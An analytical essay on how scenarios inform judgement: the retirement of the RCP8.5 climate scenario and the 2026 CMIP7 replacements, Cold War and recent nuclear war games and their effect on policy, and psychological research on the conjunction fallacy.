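RCP8.5 was not a typical no-policy scenario. *Factcheck*, an article by McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) for the climate news site Carbon Brief, explains that when RCP8.5 came out in 2011, it was meant to represent roughly the 90th percentile of the baselines in the scientific literature. About nine in ten published no-policy scenarios therefore had less forcing. (This doesn't imply a 10% probability of forcing that high, because researchers don't publish scenarios in proportion to how likely they are.) The IPCC's 2013 assessment gave a best estimate of 4.3°C of warming under RCP8.5 by 2081–2100.

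Some research papers nevertheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual", implying that it would probably happen if society took no action on the climate. This mistake was easy to make because RCP8.5, the worst case of the four scenarios, was also the only one built without climate policy, so researchers who wanted to compare action with inaction had to use it as the baseline. The phrase was also familiar, because early emissions scenarios had centred on a business-as-usual path.

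The label seemed accurate at first. In the decade before 2011, global emissions rose by 30% and coal use by nearly 50%, and clean alternatives were still expensive in most countries. Emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s. Then their growth flattened, and over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5.

In 2017, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued that RCP8.5's "return to coal" would require the world to burn five times as much coal by the end of the century, which they considered "exceptionally unlikely". This criticism applies even if RCP8.5 is treated as a no-policy scenario, because producers would still have to mine and sell that much coal. In a 2020 *Nature* article, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticized how researchers used the scenario, and urged them to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome.

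Defenders replied that high-end scenarios are necessary because some risks appear only at high levels of warming. Schneider had similarly argued in 2009 that people buy insurance against events with much less than a 5–10% chance of happening. Warming may also cause soils and oceans to release more carbon dioxide and methane, so the same human emissions could cause more forcing than assumed in the scenario. A world that burned less coal could then still end up with forcing close to 8.5 W/m².

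The critics and the defenders were mostly answering different questions. The defenders gave good reasons to run climate models at high levels of forcing, but none of those reasons shows that a fivefold increase in coal use is likely. Similarly, an engineer has good reason to test a bridge against a once-in-a-thousand-years flood, but that doesn't justify telling the town to expect one.

### The seven scenarios of 2026

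Work on the replacements began in June 2023 at a meeting in Reading, England. After several rounds of review, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues published the design in April 2026 in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*. CMIP, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, organises simulations that climate modelling centres around the world run on the same inputs. The largest models take so much computing time that the centres can run only a few scenarios, so the team had to choose them carefully.

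It chose seven, and none of them is a world without climate policy. They start from the policies that exist now and differ in whether governments weaken, keep or strengthen them, and when. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, estimated how much warming each would cause by 2100, compared with 1850–1900. He ran them through 841 versions of a simple climate model, which gives a median and a range that covers 90% of the results:

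| Scenario | What governments do | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| High | Roll back existing climate policies | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | Follow roughly the High path until the second half of the century, then cut CO₂ to net zero by 2100 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Keep the policies of 2025 and add nothing | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | Follow the Medium path until 2040, then cut CO₂ to net zero by 2100 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
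| Low | Roughly meet their pledges for 2030, then reach net zero CO₂ around 2070 | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-Negative | Act later than in Very Low, then remove more greenhouse gas than they emit | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |
| Very Low | Cut emissions as fast as seems plausible | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

("Net zero" means that people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they emit.)

The High scenario needs more than a change of policy. Nationalism revives, countries put their own security first, and international climate cooperation collapses. The long fall in the cost of renewable energy may also stop, for example because the materials for solar panels and batteries become scarce. Van Vuuren and colleagues state that High is neither business as usual nor the reference for the other scenarios.

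Medium replaces the baseline, but it rests on the odd assumption that no government adopts another climate policy for the rest of the century. It includes policies that governments are officially implementing and leaves out pledges and net-zero targets with no policy behind them. Van Vuuren and colleagues describe Medium as a benchmark and warn that it isn't a "most likely" scenario either. Hausfather estimates that warming under Medium passes 2°C around 2050 and 3°C around 2110, with a one in four chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150.

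Two of the pairs are full policy branches, with a shared past and a branch point. Medium and Medium-to-Low separate in 2040, and stronger action from then on lowers the warming in 2100 by 0.6°C. High and High-to-Low separate around the middle of the century, for a difference of 0.5°C. This second difference doesn't reflect policy alone, because the scenarios assume different societies. High uses SSP3, a world of regional rivalry, while High-to-Low uses SSP5, a rich and technologically advanced world, because the team thought such a world could change course more easily. The two scenarios in each pair also come from different integrated assessment models, though Medium and Medium-to-Low assume the same underlying society. Isolating the effect of a late policy change would require one model to run both versions in the same society.

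The temperatures in 2100 also hide much of the downside of waiting. Low-to-Negative ends up only 0.1°C warmer than Very Low, but by 2150 it has to remove 2,360 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, compared with 655 billion in Very Low. The larger amount equals about 60 years of today's emissions. A government that chose to wait because the two branches end at similar temperatures would be relying on an industry that hardly exists and on methods that are mostly still at an early stage.

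All seven scenarios also assume that climate change does no damage to farming, economic growth or any other part of human life. The team left the damage out because other researchers will use the scenarios to estimate it, and would count it twice if it were already included. However, in the stories behind High-to-Low and Medium-to-Low, governments may act because they see harm from warming that the models leave out. Van Vuuren and colleagues concede that the omission matters most for the high scenarios, where the damage would be greatest and might slow the economy and lower its emissions.

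### Why there are still no probabilities

Several research groups have published probabilistic projections of emissions since the 2001 dispute. Van Vuuren and colleagues consider these projections valuable, but decline to attach probabilities to their own scenarios because doing so requires methods and subjective judgements that researchers do not widely share. They leave the question to later research. Their reason is more modest than the one Grübler and Nakicenovic gave, because it rests on disagreement among experts and leaves open whether human choices can have probabilities at all.

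They also tell readers more about likelihood than the IPCC did in 2000. They define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, and they designed High to be as high as plausible and Very Low to be as low as plausible. They therefore expect people to judge both less likely than the scenarios in between. This rough ranking should make it harder to present High as the expected future.

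Medium now seems the scenario most likely to mislead. Its name suggests the middle of the range, and people tend to assume that the middle scenario is the central case, as Charles Goodhart warned about the Bank of England's scenarios. Detlef van Vuuren, who led the 2026 design, told Carbon Brief that the world is "now on a trajectory to 2.5-3C of warming", and Medium's 2.9°C falls inside that range. Hausfather thinks that governments will probably keep strengthening their policies, as they have for two decades, which would keep warming below Medium's level. So the experts have an overall forecast, and they give it in interviews. It would be better to publish it beside the scenarios, with a range and reasons, because a reader who sees only the seven names will probably settle on Medium.

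### RCP8.5 in American politics

By the time scientists replaced the old high-end scenarios, RCP8.5 had become a political target. Project 2025, the right-wing Heritage Foundation's list of policies for a second Trump term, called for the Environmental Protection Agency to stop using "unrealistic climate scenarios" such as those based on RCP8.5. In May 2025, a White House executive order on scientific standards said the previous government had used science in a highly misleading way, and gave RCP8.5 as one example. The order described it as a worst case with highly unlikely assumptions about coal, and noted that scientists had warned against presenting it as a likely outcome.

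Much of this was accurate and repeated what critics such as Ritchie and Dowlatabadi had written. But the order accused federal agencies only of using RCP8.5 to assess the possible effects of a "higher" warming scenario, which is what high-end scenarios are for. The order's complaint about calling the scenario likely was fair, but its objection to studying it at all was not.

On 16 May 2026, about six weeks after the new design appeared, President Trump wrote "GOOD RIDDANCE!" on his social media site and claimed that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had just admitted that its projections, which he identified as RCP8.5, were wrong. Several newspapers and broadcasters repeated the claim. McSweeney and colleagues point out that the IPCC made no such admission. It assesses scenarios that other scientists produce, and it neither developed RCP8.5 nor decided to replace it. The confusion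 is somewhat understandable because the IPCC did commission the scenarios of 2000, and many people still speak of "IPCC scenarios".

McSweeney and colleagues also object that a scenario can't be wrong in the way Trump meant, because it isn't a prediction. That is true of RCP8.5 as it was originally intended, but it is less convincing as a defence of everyone who used it, since researchers who called it "business as usual" had turned it into a bad prediction. Scientists would have been in a stronger position in 2026 if fewer of their papers had used the phrase.

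The president's post also left out that the lowest scenarios had become implausible along with the highest, because emissions didn't fall in the 2020s as those scenarios had assumed. Even in the Very Low scenario, warming now peaks at around 1.8°C before coming back down. In the High scenario, warming still has about a 60% chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150. The IAMC, a consortium of the research teams that build integrated assessment models, noted that warming could exceed 4°C even by 2100. The High scenario begins with governments rolling back their climate policies, which Hausfather observes has happened in the United States during both of Trump's terms.

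### Did policy make RCP8.5 implausible?

Two scientists who worked on the new scenarios describe the end of RCP8.5 differently. Van Vuuren told Carbon Brief that it was always a high-risk scenario but had "never been a likely outcome." Chris Smith of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria said that it wasn't implausible in 2010, but that "we've now made it an implausible future" by lowering the emissions trajectory.

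These statements are compatible, because something can be plausible without being likely. If the scenario's probability was 5% in 2010 and had fallen to almost nothing by 2026, both men would be right. But the statements suggest different lessons about policy, since governments can't take much credit for avoiding a scenario that was never likely, while the policies of the past 15 years have achieved a great deal if it was a real danger.

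Projected warming in 2100 is about 1.7°C higher under SSP5-8.5, the successor of RCP8.5, than under current policies. Hausfather attributes around 0.7°C of that gap to progress in reducing emissions, and the rest to a baseline that was never particularly likely. On these figures, anyone who treated SSP5-8.5 as the future without policy would credit the world with more than twice the progress it has made. Hausfather's split is rough, and he had criticised the business-as-usual label for years, so others might divide the gap differently.

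It is also hard to separate policy from technology. Van Vuuren and colleagues give three reasons why the high emissions in older scenarios became implausible: cheaper renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy, and recent emissions trends. The first two overlap. Schneider noted in 2006 that policies can encourage private investment and lower the cost of new technology as companies gain experience, and that almost no economic models of the time included this effect. Some of the fall in solar panel prices is therefore due to policy, although it would appear as a market effect in a model that treats technology as separate.

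RCP8.5 implied a conditional forecast that emissions could rise this high if governments adopted no climate policy. Governments did adopt some, so low emissions since then don't refute the forecast, and future emissions won't settle it either. A better test would be to run an energy model without the climate policies of the past 15 years, or the fall in costs they caused, and see how much coal the world burns. The result would depend heavily on how much of that fall the modeller attributes to policy.

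## Did nuclear war games change what leaders did?

Climate modellers choose a government's policy before they run a pathway, but players in a war game make decisions as they go, so nobody knows beforehand which branch the game will follow. American officials played many war games during the Cold War. Some later faced such decisions in reality or advised a president who did, which makes these games a good place to look for an effect on policy.

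### How a game runs

The Prussian army used war games in the 19th century to test tactics, and the US Navy used them before the Second World War to plan a war against Japan. Those games were mostly about moving forces. In the 1950s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force, developed political-military games, which added diplomacy and politics. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes a split between two RAND divisions, each of which built its own version. One hoped to predict international politics with numbers, while the other wanted to study how people use intuition and judgement in a crisis.

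Jacob Ganz, who manages a war-gaming programme at Stanford, explained the usual procedure in the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024). The organisers divide the players into teams, typically blue for the United States and its allies and red for the enemy, and give them a written account of a crisis. Each team decides what its government would do and sends in a list of political and military actions. A *control* group of experts then works out the consequences, updates the story and asks for another round of decisions, called a *move*. Afterwards everybody meets to discuss what happened.

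The players' choices create the branches, but a single game follows only one path. If two teams each have three options in each of two moves, there are 9 × 9 = 81 possible paths. Los Alamos National Laboratory and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, once reran a scenario from 2020 with new players, and the game went quite differently because of their decisions. Ian Williams of CSIS said he sees such differences even when the players have similar professional backgrounds.

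The control team has a lot of power in such a game. If it rules that bombing doesn't weaken the enemy's will, bombing will fail, however well the blue team plans it.

### The SIGMA games on Vietnam

The Pentagon's Joint Staff ran ten SIGMA games on Southeast Asia between 1962 and 1967. It held two in 1964, while President Lyndon Johnson's administration was debating whether to bomb North Vietnam and send in troops. The first ran from 6 to 9 April and had two moves and three teams of about 15 players, according to the archive record of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*. One team represented the United States and South Vietnam, another represented North Vietnam and the Viet Cong guerrillas, and the third represented China. The second game, in September, had no Chinese team. Players in the series included national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, CIA director John McCone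 and Air Force chief Curtis LeMay.

The blue team tried to bomb North Vietnam into giving up its support for the Viet Cong. Many civilian officials favoured doing this gradually, so that each attack would signal worse to come. This idea came largely from the economist Thomas Schelling, who had written about limited force as a form of bargaining. In the games, the bombing didn't work. The fighting in the South intensified, and the United States faced a long war involving more than 500,000 of its troops and large protests at home.

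Some details of the games were close to what happened. In the games, American marines landed at Da Nang on 26 February 1965, ten days before the real landing. Many of the players were planning the war and knew which steps the administration was considering, so this match is not very surprising. The correct prediction that the bombing would fail is more impressive, because that outcome depended on the North Vietnamese. Still, people remember the games that came true. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) appeared in the *Los Angeles Times*, and newspapers probably would not have run the story if the bombing had worked.

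The games influenced some players. McCone lost confidence in bombing, and so did George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department. In 1964, Ball asked his boss why they were considering air attacks after "a recently played war game that demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic". But Jacquelyn Schneider and Jacob Ganz, in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (2024), found no evidence that the results got past the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to Johnson.

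One reason is that powerful players didn't believe the results. LeMay thought the control team had underrated air power, Bundy found the results too pessimistic, and McNamara complained that the games put human emotions ahead of rational calculation. They turned out to be wrong, but their objections had some basis, because the control team was guessing at things nobody could measure, such as North Vietnamese morale and American public opinion.

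Timing also mattered. In a Hoover Institution (2024) podcast, Jacquelyn Schneider argued that games influence people who haven't yet made up their minds. She contrasted SIGMA with Schelling's Camp David games about a crisis over Berlin, which members of the Kennedy administration recalled when a real one came. By the time of SIGMA, McNamara already knew what he wanted to do. The 1965 game began on 26 July, a few days after Johnson's main meetings on sending troops, and Johnson announced the decision while the game was still running. The organisers had planned to brief senior officials for several hours but got 30 minutes.

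H. R. McMaster, a retired general who wrote a history of these decisions, thinks the administration used the games to make the military chiefs feel consulted. William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and a senior State Department official, later described the planning of spring 1964 as an "emotional safety valve" for people who might otherwise have pressed Johnson to act before the election.

Johnson might not have changed course even if he had read the reports. The historian Mark Moyar told the Hoover Institution audience that Johnson already expected a long and bloody war but believed leaving would be worse, because other Asian countries would fall to communism. Johnson needed to compare two options he thought were terrible, but the 1964 SIGMA games explored escalation and provided little information about withdrawal. Moyar also noted that the games mostly tested gradual bombing, so LeMay could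 complain that nobody had tried the heavy attack he wanted.

### Ivy League 82

Ronald Reagan mostly watched the nuclear exercise Ivy League 82, which ran from 1 to 5 March 1982, though writers sometimes describe him as a participant. According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*, which reproduces many of the planning documents, former secretary of state William Rogers played the president and former CIA director Richard Helms played the vice president. Reagan visited them in the White House Situation Room on the first day and spoke to the players by telephone on the last.

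The scenario remains classified, but the *Wall Street Journal* published an outline within weeks. In it, after fighting in several regions, the Soviets used chemical weapons and attacked an American ship with a nuclear weapon. Rogers authorised the use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and intended for use against military forces. On the fourth day, a massive Soviet attack killed him in Washington, and Helms ordered retaliation.

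Ivy League 82 left little room for branching. The Joint Staff had written in 1981 that the exercise would include a nuclear strike on North America, because the aim was to test war plans, communications and the succession to a dead president. If Rogers had talked the Soviets out of the war on the third day, he would have defeated that aim. The exercise could therefore reveal flaws in the procedures for nuclear war, but it could not show whether a president would have ended up in a nuclear war.

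Its traceable effects were also procedural. Fred Iklé, a senior Pentagon official, concluded that the government should prepare better to use the hotline to Moscow. In September 1982, Reagan signed a directive that included dispersing and hiding possible successors to the president, a procedure practised in a parallel exercise called Nine Lives.

Nobody knows what Reagan thought of it. His diary for the first day mentions only work on speeches. An aide, Thomas Reed, recalled that Reagan watched much of the United States turn into "a sea of red" on a map. The sight may have strengthened Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons but didn't cause it. The Heritage Foundation's *"1983" and "The Brink" Review* notes that he had talked about abolishing them since the 1960s.

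The briefing that prepared Reagan for the exercise shows how policy branches can mislead. Its outline listed options such as sparing certain cities and launching missiles once satellites detected an attack (launch on warning). But military planners had defined "city" in such a way that an attack sparing the cities would still have destroyed them. They also treated launch on warning as a matter for the military, so the president had no real choice about it. If the briefing followed its outline, it presented Reagan with options that weren't actually available to him.

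### Proud Prophet

Proud Prophet, which began on 13 June 1983, was a much freer game. Several hundred people from the armed forces, the CIA and the State Department took part, and play continued around the clock for 12 days. The blue team had to follow NATO's existing doctrine and a realistic version of the American nuclear war plan, while the red team used Soviet plans as American experts understood them. Schelling directed the control team. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, John Vessey, made the final decisions for blue, but stand-ins hid their involvement from the other players.

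Frank Jones of the US Army War College reconstructs the game in War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*. It started with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, followed by an invasion of West Germany. When the Soviets began to break through, Weinberger authorised low-yield nuclear artillery shells, and the Soviets replied in kind. Both sides moved on to larger weapons and then to strikes on military targets that also hit cities. They explained themselves over a hotline, but neither believed the other. In the end, Weinberger ordered the all-out attack that NATO doctrine prescribed as the last stage, and half a billion people died. The journalist William Langewiesche, quoted in the Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post *Nuclear War Games*, wrote that players had become genuinely angry by then.

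The popular claim that this result changed American nuclear policy comes largely from Paul Bracken, a political scientist who was the game's chronicler. He wrote that Weinberger and Vessey threw out several strategic ideas, including launching on warning and using nuclear weapons early, and that the game moderated the Reagan administration's thinking and rhetoric.

The declassified after-action report can't confirm this, because the government has blacked out most of it and Jones could not locate the findings or their "real world implications" in the rest. A surviving passage does support the accounts of how the game was played: what one side considers "simple and clear signals are hard for the other side to understand". Schelling ran this game, and this problem was the weakness of the theory that SIGMA had tested two decades earlier.

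The National Security Archive accepts that the game gave senior officials a sharper sense of the danger, but says that much remains to be learned about its impact. Nobody has established whether Weinberger briefed Reagan on it. The other main witness, Phillip Karber, helped create the game and was Weinberger's stand-in. He and Bracken were well placed to know what happened, but they also have a natural reason to think the game mattered.

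Some later events don't fit Bracken's claim very well. According to the Archive, Weinberger insisted on adding smaller attack options to the war plan, and these became available in the late 1980s. Reagan also got a genuine option to launch under attack later in the decade. This doesn't refute Bracken, because Weinberger could have lost faith in limited nuclear war and still wanted something less than an all-out attack available if deterrence failed. But it makes it hard to believe that the game removed these ideas from American planning. Papers from Weinberger's office just before and after June 1983 would be the best test. For now, it seems safer to rely on Bracken's more modest statement that Weinberger learned the government was badly prepared for a crisis because it didn't understand how one would develop.

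### *The Day After* and the war scare

The best direct evidence that a story affected Reagan is his diary entry about *The Day After*, a television film about the effects of a nuclear attack on people in and around Lawrence, Kansas. He watched it at Camp David on 10 October 1983, about six weeks before the broadcast, and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". He also wrote that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent a nuclear war, but he already believed that, so the entry is clearer evidence that the film affected his mood than that it changed his views. There is no comparable evidence for the war games Ivy League 82 and Proud Prophet.

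About 100 million Americans saw the film on ABC on 20 November. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University surveyed people shortly before and after the broadcast and found little change in their opinions on nuclear policy. Most viewers presumably already knew that a nuclear war would be horrible, and the film didn't recommend a policy for preventing one. Surveys like these can fail to detect slower effects. They also can't fully separate the film's effect from that of the weeks of publicity before it or the televised discussion after it, in which the secretary of state defended the administration's policy.

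The film's effect on Reagan is even harder to isolate, because in early November, between his private viewing and the broadcast, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that practised the release of nuclear weapons. Some Soviet officials may have feared that it was cover for a real attack. Reagan later called the reports of Soviet fears "really scary". *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, by Jones, Blanton and Harper, includes the phrase among its headlines.

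Historians dispute how dangerous the Able Archer exercise was. An article in War on the Rocks argues that American intelligence reports can't settle what the Soviet bloc believed and that the bloc's own archives are better evidence. It also cites Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, who doubted that warnings from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain, had much impact on the president. In November 2025, the National Security Archive (2025) republished documents about the exercise that the State Department had quietly deleted from an official history.

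In January 1984, Reagan gave a notably conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union. Proud Prophet, the film and the war scare had all come in the previous seven months, and all gave him reasons to take the softer line he already favored, so a historian could credit any of the three. To separate their effects, we would need to know what Reagan thought between one event and the next, and his diary gives only glimpses of that. The arms agreements came later, after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power and given Reagan a willing partner.

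### Many games instead of one

In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), the political scientist Reid Pauly studied the records of 26 political-military games that American officials and experts played between 1958 and 1972. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against countries that had none. They most often cited deterrence, the weapons' lack of practical use, and the harm to America's reputation from breaking a norm against using them.

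These records are good evidence of how such people argued but weaker evidence of why they held back, because players might not state their real motives in front of colleagues. Somebody with a moral objection may express it in the language of strategy, as the title of *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* suggests, so a count of arguments could understate the role of ethics. The sample also contains only games whose records survived and became public. Restraint failed in Proud Prophet, where the players had to follow the actual war plans.

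Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer designed a game as an experiment, published as *Hacking Nuclear Stability* in 2023. They ran the same fictional crisis with 580 players and varied two facts. A team might or might not have a cyberweapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command system, and its own system might or might not be vulnerable to one. That makes four versions:

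| | Own system is secure | Own system is vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| **Team has no cyberweapon** | Neither side has an advantage | Only the enemy has an advantage |
| **Team has a cyberweapon** | Only the team has an advantage | Both sides are exposed |

The researchers found that vulnerable teams did not rush to use nuclear weapons, although many strategists had feared they would strike first, before losing control of their weapons. The researchers were more worried by teams with a cyberweapon, which tended to trust it too much and attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. Vulnerable teams sometimes gave commanders advance permission to launch or automated part of the launch process, which raises the risk of an accident. Because the rest of the crisis stayed the same, this design isolates the effect of a single change.

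The largest recent study of nuclear escalation between the United States and China was a joint project of CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Mark Cancian and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Armageddon*, had 85 participants play a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, set in 2028, in 15 separate runs:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Ceasefire, with Chinese forces leaving Taiwan | 5 |
| Ceasefire, with China keeping part of Taiwan | 5 |
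| General nuclear war | 3 |
| Chinese forces on Taiwan destroyed, and a return to the situation before the war | 1 |
| No settlement by the end of play | 1 |

In 12 of the runs, the invasion ran into serious trouble, and in seven of those the Chinese team used nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. In three runs, the American team responded by hitting Chinese cities, or targets inside them, and all three ended in general nuclear war. In the only run where it responded with a few nuclear weapons against Chinese troops on Taiwan, the fighting then stopped. The report calls this kind of strike the best nuclear response, but one run is very little evidence for a recommendation on which millions of lives could depend.

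The players' reasoning may be the most useful result. American and Japanese forces typically lost 270 aircraft and 20 ships in the first week. Two American teams were so shaken that they thought they were losing, while the control team thought the war was going normally and expected them to recover. One of these teams accepted a bad settlement, and the other used nuclear weapons first. A planner writing a scenario alone would probably have given the Americans the same information as the control team and missed this path to nuclear war.

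Matthew Cancian's *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) used the 15 runs to argue against building more nuclear weapons, noting that the Chinese teams knew about America's larger arsenal and took the risk anyway. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank that had already called for a larger arsenal, drew nearly the opposite lesson from a single exercise with 15 people. It concluded that nuclear escalation over Taiwan could be contained and that the United States would run short of smaller nuclear weapons. *Over the Brink* (2024), from the think tank CNAS, drew on two exercises and also found that a limited nuclear exchange need not grow into a general war. Organisers choose the starting crisis, the players and the control group, so there is reason to be wary when a handful of runs supports what the organisers already believed.

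### Why three runs in fifteen don't make a 20% risk

General nuclear war occurred in 20% of the CSIS–MIT runs simulating an invasion of Taiwan, but Mark Cancian and colleagues warn that readers can't infer the probability of nuclear use from their results.

Fifteen runs are a small sample. Even if each run were a fair draw from all the ways the real war could go, three cases in 15 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 48% for the true probability.

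The runs also weren't a representative sample of how a real conflict might go. The players knew that nobody would die. They acted as military commanders, and the organisers deliberately kept politics in the background. A real president or Chinese leader might refuse to use nuclear weapons, or might use them for reasons that no commander would consider.

The result also depends on the rules. The 20% is the product of three rates: how often the invasion got into trouble, how often the Chinese team then used nuclear weapons, and how often general war followed.

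12/15 × 7/12 × 3/7 = 3/15 = 20%

The first of these comes largely from the models of conventional combat, which tended to produce early Chinese success followed by setbacks. Suppose that different models had put the invasion in trouble in only five runs out of 15, and that the players would have reacted just as before:

5/15 × 7/12 × 3/7 ≈ 8%

The frequency of nuclear war falls by more than half although nobody playing the game has become more cautious.

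More runs would fix only the small sample size. The Heritage Foundation had the language model GPT-5.1 simulate its scenario 100 times, randomly varying assumptions such as the strength of alliances and the leaders' appetite for risk. If 20 of 100 such runs ended in nuclear war, the confidence interval would shrink to roughly 13–29%. But this would only estimate more precisely how the language model behaves under those assumptions, which may have little to do with how Chinese and American leaders would behave.

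Games are better at showing that something can happen than at showing how likely it is. One run was enough to show that a well-informed American team could start a nuclear war because it misread normal losses as defeat, and a military staff can prepare for that without knowing the odds. Similarly, the tabletop exercises behind *AI 2027* could suggest moves its writers had overlooked, but they couldn't show how likely a vote to slow down was.

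Comparisons between versions of a game are also more trustworthy than the raw frequencies. If players take too many risks because nothing is at stake, they will do so in every version of the cyber game, and much of the error may cancel out when researchers compare versions. It won't cancel if the lack of real danger matters more in one version than in another. For example, players with a cyberweapon might be bold only because failure has no real consequences, whereas a real president might not risk the country's survival on an untested weapon.

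## Do vivid stories distort judgements of probability?

Someone who reads a scenario has only an impression of how likely it is, whereas the organisers of a war game have a set of runs to count. Psychologists have studied such impressions since the 1970s and found that details, causes and vivid outcomes can all make a story seem more likely.

### How likely is a long story?

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the whole story happens as told is:

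0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

A story can be unlikely as a whole even if each step in it is likely. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 95% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole story has about a 60% chance. Adding an eleventh step lowers that chance unless the step is certain to follow from the others. But if the new step explains something that had puzzled the reader, the reader will find the story more convincing even though it is now less likely.

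The story's ending can still be likely, because other paths may lead to it. Suppose half of the futures that depart from the ten-step story still reach the same ending. The chance of that ending is then 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.5 ≈ 55%. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps in *AI 2027* and gets a tiny number has shown that this particular path to AI takeover is unlikely, but has shown little about how likely takeover is overall.

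### Forecasters and an invasion of Poland

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. People who judge otherwise commit the *conjunction fallacy*. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman report testing for it among 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work.

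One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The forecasters also answered a question about oil, and a separate sample of 245 students answered one about a flood. In each case, different people judged the two versions:

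| Outcome | Estimate for the outcome alone | Estimate with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| Break in US-Soviet relations | 0.14% | 0.47% (Soviet invasion of Poland) |
| 30% fall in American oil consumption | 0.22% | 0.36% (dramatic rise in oil prices) |
| Flood that drowns over 1,000 people in North America | 2.2% | 3.1% (earthquake in California) |

(The figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

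The forecasters who judged the Polish story gave it more than three times the probability that the other group gave to a breakdown in relations alone. The inconsistency is probably larger than this, because relations could also have broken down without an invasion. If half the probability of a breakdown came from cases without an invasion, someone who gave the story 0.47% should have given the breakdown 0.94%, almost seven times the other group's estimate.

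Tversky and Kahneman thought people were responding to how well the cause explained the effect. They found something similar with motives. Students read about a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, and ranked what the police might conclude. 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. In another group, the statement added that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, and the figure was 50%.

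In other problems of this type, a motive tended to raise the estimate when it explained the act, seemed fairly likely in itself and wasn't obvious beforehand. A good scenario writer looks for much the same qualities. In *AI 2027*, for instance, a Chinese rival is two months behind, which explains why a worried committee would keep using a model it distrusts.

In the forecasters' defence, each of them saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Perhaps those who judged the break in relations alone hadn't thought of Poland, and the story reminded the others of a real danger. The smaller difference for oil fits this, since a large fall in consumption already brings high prices to mind, as Tversky and Kahneman suggested. If so, the story improved the forecast by pointing out a path that people had overlooked, as scenario planners hope it will. This probably explains part of the result,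 but it can't explain all of it, because many people make the same error when they see both statements side by side.

### Does the fallacy depend on wording?

The best-known example is Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the feminist bank teller.

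In case students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, the researchers changed the statement to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Even then, 57% of a new group rated the narrower description as more likely. When students could choose which statement to bet $10 on, 56% chose the narrower one, even though it couldn't be more likely to be true. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better, but 36% still made the error.

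Asking for counts instead of percentages made a larger difference in a question about a health survey. When students estimated percentages, 65% gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When they estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25% did so. The share fell to 11% among students who also estimated how many of the men were over 55. Counting seems to help people see that one group is part of the other.

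The psychologist Ralph Hertwig argued that asking for counts could eliminate the fallacy if the wording was clear. In ordinary English, "bank tellers and feminists" can mean everybody in either group, just as "friends and colleagues" does. Daniel Kahneman disagreed, and the two designed a set of experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as referee. They published the results in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description, and different groups got different descriptions.

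When participants judged only the description of Linda, Hertwig was right. The average estimate was 21 for bank tellers. For bank tellers who were also feminists, it was 30 when the two were joined by "and", but 22 with his clearer phrase, "and are". When participants also ranked and judged five other descriptions, the error appeared with both phrases. Kahneman suspected that people analyse a description they see alone, but judge by resemblance when they compare several. If he was right, people may be more prone to the error when they see a set of scenarios side by side than when they see a single scenario.

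A larger replication doesn't fully support either man. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test with 1,032 people online, who judged one description of each character. Participants estimated that about 10 in 100 people like Linda were bank tellers and about 19 were feminist bank tellers, whichever phrase the question used, so the clearer wording didn't reduce the fallacy. But the fallacy didn't appear for another character, James, a rebellious young man from a family of artists. Participants put the number of Republicans at 18 and Republican artists at 15.

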